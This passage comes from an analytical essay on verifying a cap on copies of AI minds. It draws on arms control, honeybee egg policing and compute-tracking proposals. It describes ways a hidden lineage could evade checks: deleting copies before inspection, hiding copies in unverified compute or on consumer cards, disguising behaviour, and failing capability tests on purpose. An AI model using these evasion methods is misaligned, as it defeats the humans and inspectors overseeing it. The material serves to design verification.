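The last row probably matters most. Fifty extra warheads would not have let Russia escape retaliation from American submarines. By contrast, the World Health Organization estimated in 1970 that 50 kilograms of anthrax, released upwind of a city of half a million people, could kill 95,000 of them.

### The failure of 2001 and the talks since

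After the Soviet revelations, BWC members began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. By April 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, sent inspectors to some of them at random, and allowed members to request an investigation of a suspicious site.

In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft and said no amendment could fix it. American officials argued the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who would leave the weapons laboratory off the list. They also said inspectors might learn commercial secrets and American plans for defending against germ weapons. Drug companies had similar concerns. European governments thought an imperfect system would still deter some cheating. Critics noted that the Nevada project was the kind of work the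 United States might have had to explain.

The American objection was sound for a laboratory the size of the one in Nevada. It is much less convincing for the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and had factories that would have been awkward either to declare or to leave out of a declaration. Regular visits might not have proved the purpose of the Stepnogorsk plant, but its oversized fermenters would have given other governments a reason to ask about it.

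Other disputes had also slowed the talks, including one that continues today over whether countries could go on restricting exports of biological equipment. In 2022 the members set up a new working group, which is due to report to a conference in 2027 on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the group's August session only five days of negotiation remained. Members had moved closer on a proposed body to review scientific developments, but not on controls over transfers of materials and technology. In a message to the group on December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

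### Timely warning

Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 what he expected of verification. If the other side went beyond a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out soon enough to respond and deny it any benefit. This standard of timely warning requires

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheat needs

Trying to detect every breach would be much more expensive and would require inspectors to see far more of each country's secrets. It would also add little safety where small breaches are harmless. New START's inspectors could have missed ten warheads without harm, and a larger increase would have taken time and been easier to notice.

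The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, applies the same idea using specific numbers. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that amount within a month if the plutonium is ready to work with, but allows three months if it is still inside spent fuel, because extracting it takes time.

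This approach works poorly against biological weapons. A party that cheats may need only weeks to produce enough for an attack, and the others may not learn of the breach until people fall ill. The approach works better against a large mobilization like the one the Soviet Union planned, which would have involved preparing whole factories.

For copies, the time available to detect cheating depends on how fast a hidden lineage can grow. In the earlier example of ten lineages, a cheat that doubled every month reached breakout after ten months. If the others need three months to agree on and carry out a response, they must detect the cheat within seven. A 95% chance of doing so requires about a 35% chance of detection each month. If the cheat doubles only every six months, breakout takes five years, so the others have 57 months to detect it and need only about a 5% chance each month. Limiting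 how fast anyone can acquire hardware may therefore help more than improving inspections. Responding faster also helps, because it leaves more time for detection.

### Stored copies and running copies

A stored copy is much more like a seed culture than a missile. It is small and easy to duplicate, and no search could establish that every duplicate was gone. But a copy can't work or vote until it is run, and running a million copies takes a great deal of hardware, just as producing enough anthrax to fill bombs takes fermentation tanks. New START left stored warheads uncounted and limited the missiles and bombers needed to deliver them. The parties could similarly leave stored copies uncounted and limit the hardware needed to run them.

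The limit would have to cover idle machines as well as busy ones. Stepnogorsk was dangerous because it could start production quickly, and New START's limit on launchers also covered empty ones. A limit on all computing hardware would also avoid the BWC's problem of judging intent, since inspectors would not need to decide what each machine was for. However, chips are harder to find than missile silos because they are far smaller than missiles and have many lawful uses.

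Inspectors could also borrow a method from arms control by asking a lineage to list which copies were running on which machines, then picking a few machines to examine. They would often miss small frauds but rarely large ones. The weak point is that a lineage could delete a hidden copy in seconds. Moving a missile takes hours, and New START forbade hosts to move missiles off a base once inspectors had named it. A lineage would have to freeze its machines before handing over the list.

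Defectors may help less than they did with Biopreparat. If each of 60,000 employees has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects is over 99%. If the employees are instead identical copies that all reach the same decision, that chance is only one in 10,000. Real copies would diverge, which would raise the chance of a defection. But even among Biopreparat's human employees, no one as senior as Pasechnik came forward until fourteen years after the ban took effect.

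Neither regime is evidence that many equal parties can enforce a strict limit. New START had only two parties, each able to match whatever the other did, while the BWC had many members but no inspectors and no reliable punishment. Combining the BWC's wide membership with New START's checks would also take a lot of work. Two countries that each inspect the other 18 times a year carry out 36 inspections. If ten lineages all inspected one another as often, they would carry out 1,620. They could make far fewer visits by sharing their results, but each would then depend mostly on reports from its rivals' inspectors.

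## Honeybees: workers that destroy one another's eggs

A full-sized honeybee colony has one queen, who lays nearly all the eggs, and 30,000 to 40,000 workers, all of them female. Workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries, and unfertilized bee eggs develop into males, so any worker could have sons. A few try, but other workers eat most of their eggs within hours. Biologists call this worker policing. It limits reproduction itself, as a cap on copying would, and the workers enforce it on one another as equals.

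Honeybee workers do the policing, so the queen is not a ruler in this system. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that queens of many other species eat workers' eggs themselves, especially in small colonies. Policing by the queen has its own weakness, since bumblebee workers sometimes kill her and then lay eggs.

### Sons, brothers and nephews

Natural selection can favour helping a relative to reproduce, because relatives share many genes. A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that a gene picked at random from her is also in him by descent. A male has a single set of genes, all from his mother, and passes the whole set to each daughter. Workers with the same father therefore share three-quarters of their genes, while those with different fathers share a quarter. A worker's son gets half of her genes, so she is related by 1/2 to her own sons,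 1/4 to the queen's sons, 3/8 to a full sister's sons and 1/8 to a half-sister's sons.

If the queen mates with n males and each fathers an equal share of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

(1/n)(3/8) + (1 − 1/n)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4n)

A worker's average relatedness to her nephews drops below 0.25 when the queen mates with more than two males. A worker that eats another worker's egg then frees the cell for one of the queen's eggs, replacing a nephew with a brother who is, on average, more closely related to her. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989, *Worker policing in the honeybee*). With ten mates, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to her brothers and, on average, 0.15 to her nephews.

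A worker's own sons are still just as valuable to her. On these figures, she would do best by laying eggs herself and eating everyone else's, and a lineage under a cap has the same temptation. The system therefore doesn't depend on enforcers obeying the rule themselves. It also avoids Barrett's difficulty that punishing a cheat hurts the punishers, because a bee gains from the act of destroying a nephew.

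### How many eggs get through

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the idea by giving colonies male eggs laid by queens and by workers. The workers allowed fewer than one in 100 of the worker-laid eggs to develop. But in experiments of this kind, where researchers moved the eggs with forceps, workers also destroyed about half of the queen-laid eggs, a rate that would make policing very wasteful.

*Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014) tracked queen-laid eggs that nobody had handled. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6% of the eggs in male cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells. The queen replaced 85% of the missing eggs in male cells and 61% of those in worker cells within three days. These figures imply that less than 2% of her eggs were lost without being replaced.

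*Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (Visscher, 1996) examined how often workers lay in an ordinary colony. Visscher chose four colonies in which the queen had an uncommon form of an enzyme that most of her workers did not share. A new egg contains only its mother's form of the enzyme, so he could recognize many of the workers' eggs. Of 413 eggs up to two hours old, 8 could not have been the queen's, compared with only 4 of 1,549 eggs left overnight.

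Visscher also put worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies and counted them every 15 minutes. The bees removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute, so half were gone in less than half an hour. Working backwards, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though his data are consistent with anything from 4% to 14%. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Fewer than 0.01% of the workers, or at most four bees in a colony of 40,000, would be enough to lay all these eggs.

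If the bees had kept up that pace for three days, no worker-laid egg would have survived. Some do survive, so an egg that lasts long enough must become harder to recognize or less likely to attract attention. Once it hatches, it is safe, because workers do not distinguish workers' larvae from the queen's. Enforcement also weakens when a colony is dividing. A later count found that workers' sons made up to 6.2% of males during swarming and no more than 2% afterwards.

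### Whether policing deters

Eating eggs limits the number of workers' sons, but it may also explain why so few workers lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers compare actual laying with what kinship alone would produce. Without policing, a worker that starts to lay gains sons but stops helping the colony. In a large colony, selection should settle at the point where the share of workers that lay is

(1 − R)/(1 + R)

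where R is the relatedness between workers. With ten fathers R is about 0.3, and the formula gives 54%. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, about 40% of workers lay. With a queen present, the figure is between 0.01% and 0.1%.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of policing, because a colony without a queen is dying and its workers have little to lose by neglecting their other duties. Better evidence comes from comparing the honeybee with nine species of wasp, all in colonies with a queen. The more reliably a species destroys workers' eggs, the fewer of its workers try to lay. Closer kinship makes workers less likely to lay when there is no queen, but in colonies with a queen, more workers lay in the species where they are more closely related. Ten species is a small sample, but this reversal is hard to explain if kinship keeps most workers from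 laying.

Workers also use food to limit how many larvae become queens. A female larva becomes a queen only if workers raise her in a large cell and feed her royal jelly. Models suggest that if honeybee larvae could decide for themselves, 56% would become queens, but only about 0.01% do. In *Melipona* stingless bees, future queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so workers can't ration the larvae's food. Up to 20% of the females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus.

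### Other explanations for policing

Lineages of digital minds would not usually be related to one another. If policing depends on the difference in relatedness between a brother and a nephew, honeybees are a poor model for them. Honeybees would be a better model if workers police because unrestrained laying harms the whole colony.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, favoured this second explanation. In their analysis of 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, relatedness had no apparent effect on how many males were workers' sons. Policing also occurs in species whose queens mate only once, where workers are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. Ratnieks and Wenseleers respond with a larger sample of 90 species, in which workers' sons make up 0.14% of males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and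 14% where they are more closely related to other workers' sons. They concede that relatedness leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa can produce daughters without mating. This makes them equally related to workers' eggs and the queen's, which removes the kinship reason for policing. Cape bees often police anyway, which suggests that uncontrolled laying harms the colony. But when Beekman, Good and colleagues tested three Cape colonies for *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)* (2002), one did not police at all.

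The ant *Camponotus floridanus* is hard to explain on either account. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers ignore one another's eggs while the colony is small and destroy them once it has grown, although relatedness stays the same throughout. The workers also ignore eggs at the stage when a laying worker does the colony the most harm. But workers in small colonies do not seem to lay eggs, so there may be nothing there to police.

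Another proposal was that honeybees remove worker-laid eggs because those eggs would not hatch. Two studies found that worker-laid eggs hatch less often than the queen's, but one found no difference and another found that the queen's did slightly worse. If the proposal were right, workers should also remove the queen's dead eggs, but they leave them alone. Kinship and colony efficiency probably both matter, in proportions that differ between species. The efficiency evidence is more encouraging for a copying cap because it suggests that a shared loss can sustain policing without kinship.

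### The Cape honeybee clone

If the other workers fail to destroy an ordinary worker's egg, it becomes a son, which cannot lay eggs, so her gain does not compound. A Cape honeybee worker's daughters can produce daughters of their own, like a lineage of digital minds whose hidden copies make more copies.

A beekeeper named Onions described Cape workers taking over other bees' colonies as early as 1912. In their own region near the southern coast, Cape workers rarely lay eggs while a queen is present, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape colonies to northern South Africa, among hives of the African honeybee, a neighbouring subspecies. *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) cites an estimate that Cape workers then took over 30,000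 African colonies in the Highveld, the high plateau of the interior.

Genetic tests traced the parasites to a single worker. At nearly every place the researchers examined in the DNA, the whole population had at most two variants, which is all that one bee can carry. Biologists call the lineage a pseudo-clone because the way it reproduces shuffles its genes slightly. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) puts the lineage's range at about 275,000 square kilometres, larger than the United Kingdom, and the losses at thousands of colonies a year.

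The takeover begins when a Cape worker wanders into a host colony, flies there from a distance or arrives with a swarm. In one experiment, researchers marked 12,034 bees of both subspecies and their hybrids. Ten days later they found 579 in other hives at the same site and 89 at different sites. Cape bees were the most likely to reach a different site. *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers* (Beekman, Wossler and colleagues, 2002) found that guards at the entrance don't single out the parasites.

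Once inside, a parasite develops her ovaries even though the host queen is present, and the other workers leave her eggs alone (Martin, Beekman and colleagues, 2002, *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*). Chemical mimicry probably explains this. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* reports that Cape workers produce several of the queen's secretions, including compounds found on her eggs, and that their hosts treat them as false queens. Researchers have struggled to identify the exact signal that protects a queen's eggs. In *Searching for the egg-marking signal in honeybees*, Martin, Châline and colleagues saw no difference between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs, even under an electron microscope.

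The hosts feed the parasite's larvae better than their own. The parasite's larvae grow into more laying workers, which do little foraging. The host queen disappears, for reasons nobody has established, and the colony dies after about nine weeks on average. By then some of the parasite's descendants have moved to other colonies. If each dying colony infected two others, fifteen rounds of nine weeks would destroy more than 30,000 colonies in about two and a half years. Beekeepers helped spread the parasite by moving infested hives around the country.

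African colonies have some defence against the clone. Neumann and Pirk put 50 young workers of the clone into each of four small colonies, removed the survivors after ten days, and introduced a fresh batch 36 hours later. The clone lost 19.7% of its workers a day the first time and 39.4% the second. Losses of ordinary Cape workers also rose, from 16.8% to 31.4%. The clone's losses may have been heavier because its members are so alike that a colony that has met some of them can recognize the rest.

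A parasite needs about six and a half days to begin laying. At the first rate about 24% would last that long, and at the second about 4%, or two bees out of 50. Even the better defence may not be enough, because a single worker founded the whole lineage.

### Policing copies as bees police eggs

Bees can leave enforcement to whichever worker finds an egg, because checking it takes little effort and each worker gains by removing it. Lineages could do the same if enforcement took few enough resources. In the earlier example of ten lineages, when one runs an extra batch of copies, each of the other nine loses 10 a month. If finding such batches and shutting them down takes 6 a month, any one of the nine gains by doing it alone. If it takes 30, each would rather leave it to another lineage, even though together they are losing 90.

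Illicit copies of a digital mind would be harder to recognize than illicit eggs. Every egg that the queen did not lay is illicit, so a worker doesn't need to count. Under a cap of 100 copies, the hundredth copy is legal and the 101st is not, although the two may be identical. The parties would need to mark permitted copies, and the Cape clone shows what can happen when a cheat reproduces the mark and its offspring can reproduce too. A hidden lineage might be as uniform as the clone, in which case recognizing one copy would help in finding the others, but it could also deliberately vary its copies' outward behaviour.

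Controlling food may be a more useful precedent than destroying eggs. Honeybee workers can keep a larva from becoming a queen by limiting her food, without having to judge her intentions. Limits on compute would restrict copying in a similar way. They could fail if the other agents had no control over each agent's supply, as happens in *Melipona* bees, whose larvae grow in sealed cells with their own food and become queens in far greater numbers than the colony needs.

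Bees also inherit their policing. Over many generations, selection made workers less likely to lay, without any negotiation or any worker calculating the odds of detection. Digital minds could respond to a new inspection rule the same day, which is an advantage, but they would have to agree on the rule first. Inherited defences can also fail against an unfamiliar threat, as they did when beekeepers brought the African colonies a worker that could clone herself. A newly trained mind might be just as unfamiliar to the lineages that had agreed on a cap.

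Honeybee workers share one nest, where they can inspect any cell and an egg stays in place for three days. AI lineages, however, would keep their copies on private machines, possibly in different countries. Even some bees evade inspection, as when workers of the dwarf honeybee *Apis florea* lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing.

Finally, colonies compete as units. A colony that wastes labour on rival egg-layers is likely to raise fewer swarms than its neighbours, so selection can remove colonies that police poorly. Selection could also maintain policing among copies within a lineage if whole lineages competed in the same way. It could not do much for a single worldwide agreement between lineages, because there would be no other agreement to replace it if it failed.

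## Finding hidden computing hardware

A lineage that keeps its copies on private machines still has to get the machines, so compute is the natural thing to cap. A cap is also easier to enforce because few companies can make the best processors. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how far governments could use this concentration to enforce an agreement on AI. It focuses on governments that want to stop one another from training dangerous models, so some of its conclusions change when the aim is to limit copies.

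Their principle is that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement. To do this, inspectors must track new chips, watch declared facilities and find hidden ones.

### Tracking new chips

Inspectors would track every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared facility. Nobody could ship a chip anywhere else without permission, and a factory whose chips inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because governments could halt production at a handful of plants if tracking failed.

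This may be the most valuable of the three tasks for enforcing a copying cap. A hidden lineage that can't get new chips must stop doubling once it has filled the machines it hid at the start. It also can't replace those machines as they wear out. The other parties would still have to search for hidden hardware, but mainly when the agreement began.

### Watching declared facilities

At a declared site, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work on other machines to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the ultimate safeguard, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

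Detecting extra copies is harder than detecting a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks. An extra copy might need only one chip and might look much like the permitted work next to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all of its uses. One of its more promising tools is a limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The limit would block large training runs spread over many groups but leave enough capacity for text, so undeclared copies could keep working. But it would slow down moving a mind elsewhere. A one-terabyte file would take about twelve days to transfer at one megabyte a second.

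A site could also account for enough of its computing time to show that the remainder is too small for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each copy needs one, and inspectors can verify 97% of the computing time. The other 3% could run 300 undeclared copies around the clock. A gap of that size would rarely matter when inspectors are looking for a large training run, but across millions of declared chips it could hide more copies than a secret data centre would.

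### What shows from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish where they are. When Epoch AI looked for the buildings, concentrating on the largest, it found facilities housing 15% of the total.

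To compare sites with different chips, researchers convert their computing power into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need large chillers or several cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out in satellite images. One program that searched these images detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

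A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which the United States has millions. Electricity records are therefore little better than satellites for finding facilities this small. Even at 10 megawatts, the records can be misleading because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power day and night.

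Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They caution that this threshold comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Someone who is trying can weaken or disguise some of the signals, so Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest of these to be difficult to conceal.

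### Adding other checks

Since no single method is reliable, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks. Security features built into the chips would record what the chips ran. Devices on the cables would record the data passing between chips, and separate sensors would measure signals such as power use. The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which could begin fairly soon. The technical layers need much more engineering work, and until it is done, a determined state could probably defeat them.

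If each of the six layers independently had an even chance of missing a breach, all six would miss one breach in 64. But the technical layers apply mainly to chips that inspectors already know about, so only the three human layers would remain at a secret site, and together they would miss one breach in eight. If copies of a single mind ran the site and all kept quiet, only intelligence work could reveal a breach, and it would miss half of them.

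A chip that reported its own location would make hidden hardware easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a design in which the chip replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and the main danger is that someone extracts the key and uses it to fake the location. Until secure versions exist, inspectors would have to visit sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

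The same report recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a single model across many separate sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. This reason applies even more strongly to copies of a mind, which can work in different cities without any connection between them.

This monitoring could create the central authority that decentralized enforcement is supposed to avoid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, especially where the same device both checks a chip and can shut it down. Whoever controlled such a device in every chip would effectively be a singleton. The suggested safeguard is to require several parties to approve each shutdown. This would suit an agreement between equals, but it would slow their response to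 cheating.

### How many minds could stay hidden

Hanson assumed that a brain model running at human speed would need 10^15 instructions a second. An H100 can perform roughly that many operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, so his assumption implies about one chip per mind. It could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The table covers that range, treating each of the 20.2 million chips as one H100.

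| Operations per second per mind | Minds on 10,000 chips | Minds on 100,000 chips | Minds on a million untraced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10^15 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10^17 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of all chips | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The number of hidden minds changes by a factor of 10,000 from the top row to the bottom, but their share of the world's computing power stays the same. If minds need less compute than Hanson thought, the honest parties can run more of them too. Uncertainty about how much compute a mind needs therefore matters a lot if the worry is how many hidden minds might be voting or suffering. It matters much less in a contest of strength, because a cheat with 10,000 hidden chips has one two-thousandth of the world's computing power however many minds those chips support.

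This is reassuring only if the honest parties use most of the world's chips. In the earlier example, with ten lineages of 100 copies each, a cheat could outnumber the other nine by hiding about 800 extra copies. On Hanson's assumption, those copies would need 800 chips and less than a megawatt, far below what satellites can reliably detect. If the ten lineages instead divided all 20.2 million chips equally, the cheat would have to hide another 16 million chips. A tight cap on copies is therefore much harder to enforce than a loose one, unless the parties also account for the chips that the cap leaves idle or held by others.

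Unverified computing time at declared sites could be a bigger problem than secret sites. If inspectors could verify only 97% of the work on the 15.7 million traced chips, the other 3% could run about 470,000 minds, as many as 47 secret sites of 10,000 chips each could run. Owners would have to cheat at many sites at once to use all of it, which would be risky. But a lineage with permission to use a few hundred thousand chips could gain more from a small error in the accounts than from building a secret facility.

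Memory requirements might reduce all these numbers for emulations. Hanson also assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 bits of fast memory, which is 125 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one mind would need the memory of about 1,560 chips, and a site with 10,000 chips would hold six minds. Present AI models need far less memory, so the same building might contain six emulated people or a million AI workers, and it would look the same from outside in either case.

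### When agents are the parties

Most of these schemes assume that the parties are states. A government has known borders, can send officers into a building, and has a rival that can ask to inspect the same building. A lineage of digital minds might lack all three. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that operate beyond human control, earn money and buy their own computing power. Such an agent could rent machines in a dozen countries without owning any.

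That weakens the evidence from tracing chips. Epoch AI's 15.7 million chips have known owners, but many of these are cloud companies that rent computing time to others. A register of owners would not show which lineage was running on a chip in any given week. The cloud companies would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. Of the eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would require such checks. In an agreement among agents, they would probably need to be a high priority.

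Agents could examine satellite images as well as anyone, and more patiently. But to inspect a building, they would need people or robots, and a government's permission to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. A lineage may have no home country, and the nearest equivalent is the company or country that hosts its machines. If the hosts did the inspecting, the agents would be enforcing their agreement with the help of an outside authority that could also turn them off.

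An agreement that relies on TSMC refusing to supply cheats gives TSMC, and the governments that influence it, a great deal of power over the parties. But this power is divided, because no company can make advanced chips alone. ASML could stop selling TSMC lithography machines, and TSMC could do little with its processors if the memory makers stopped selling. Each company can obstruct the others, so none can supply a favoured lineage without their cooperation. This is closer to mutual enforcement than to rule by a central authority, although the companies with this power are not parties to the cap.

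#### If agents build their own chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is unrealistic at present because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If older or simpler chips became good enough, covert factories would become feasible, but they would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centres they supplied. Inspectors could also track the equipment that factories need.

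A chip factory that one lineage ran openly would be a harder problem. The other parties could no longer stop the lineage's growth by asking a supplier to refuse it chips, so they would have to rely on inspectors at the factory gates. They could still limit the lineage's electricity, at least until it generated its own.

#### If ordinary computers are enough

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. That may be reasonable for large training runs, which are hard to divide among home computers, but it is harder to justify for copies. If a gaming card does a tenth of the work of an H100, then on Hanson's assumption ten cards could run one mind, provided they had enough memory and could exchange data quickly. At the lower figure of 10^13 operations a second per mind, a single card could run ten minds, and inspectors could not visit every house that has one of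 these cards.

A hidden lineage would still have to get access to the cards. Buying a million of them might attract attention, and stealing time on other people's computers would slow those computers and give their owners a reason to complain. Their complaints might be more useful evidence than satellite data. But the parties could no longer assume that the number of hidden machines was fixed, because hundreds of companies and millions of customers buy and sell such hardware.

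#### If each mind needs less compute every year

Suppose the compute needed to run a mind falls by two-thirds each year. At first, 10,000 minds need 10,000 chips and a site that satellites can usually find. Two years later, they need about 1,100 chips, and the site looks like a supermarket from above. After four years, they need about 120 chips, which would almost fit in one shipping container. Even if satellites could still detect sites as well as before, they could miss about eighty times as many minds as at the start.

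*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish thinks regulators who look only at training runs above 10^26 would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25. The same site of 10,000 H100s could pass that threshold in a month.

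On LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had spoken only of most models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more compute. That is a fair correction, but if efficiency keeps improving, it means only a short delay before unmonitored clusters are large enough.

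Hidden minds could avoid any particular kind of chip more easily than they could avoid using electricity. At 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, each chip uses about a kilowatt, including cooling. On Hanson's assumption, a million hidden minds would need a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. If energy efficiency improved a hundredfold, they would need 10 megawatts, which is at the edge of what satellites can detect. A very large population would therefore remain hard to hide in one place for some years, but not indefinitely, and it could be hidden sooner if it were spread over many places. The parties only need to find it while they can still respond, but they would have to keep recalculating how long they had.

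### Choosing the yardstick

Limits on hardware lose their meaning as software improves, so some developers would rather limit how capable the minds are. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring this by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for n words, then

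perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words each time. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

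Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the proposal so far has no provision for checking compliance.

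Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Loss measures only the first stage. In the figures that Faisal reproduces, three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set between those losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

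Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend.

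*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to the first Z in the test text, which makes the formula above infinite, so the model would appear extremely weak by this measure. Anyone would notice that trick, but a subtler one might require auditors to read the training data and program, and perhaps retrain the model to recover abilities that its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues add that the auditors might not always agree on what counts as gaming.

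They support the proposal anyway, as a start that others could improve. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Someone could steal the accumulated discoveries, and a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once. The unused methods would be a reserve, much like a lineage's idle machines.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the AI evaluator METR who thinks perplexity is a better guide for pacing than compute, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's abilities, of whether it can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

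Perplexity is a poor measure for a copying cap because a lineage has the same score whether it runs one copy or a million, and an emulation has no text-prediction training to measure. At best, it could serve as a second limit, on how capable each mind may be. Rivals would struggle to check that limit, because any limit on ability rewards a party for looking weaker than it is, and a mind that understood the test could fail it on purpose. It is harder for a lineage to hide chips and their electricity use, which others can look for without its help. Independent parties are probably better off with a crude measure they can check themselves than with an accurate one that depends on the honesty of the party being measured.

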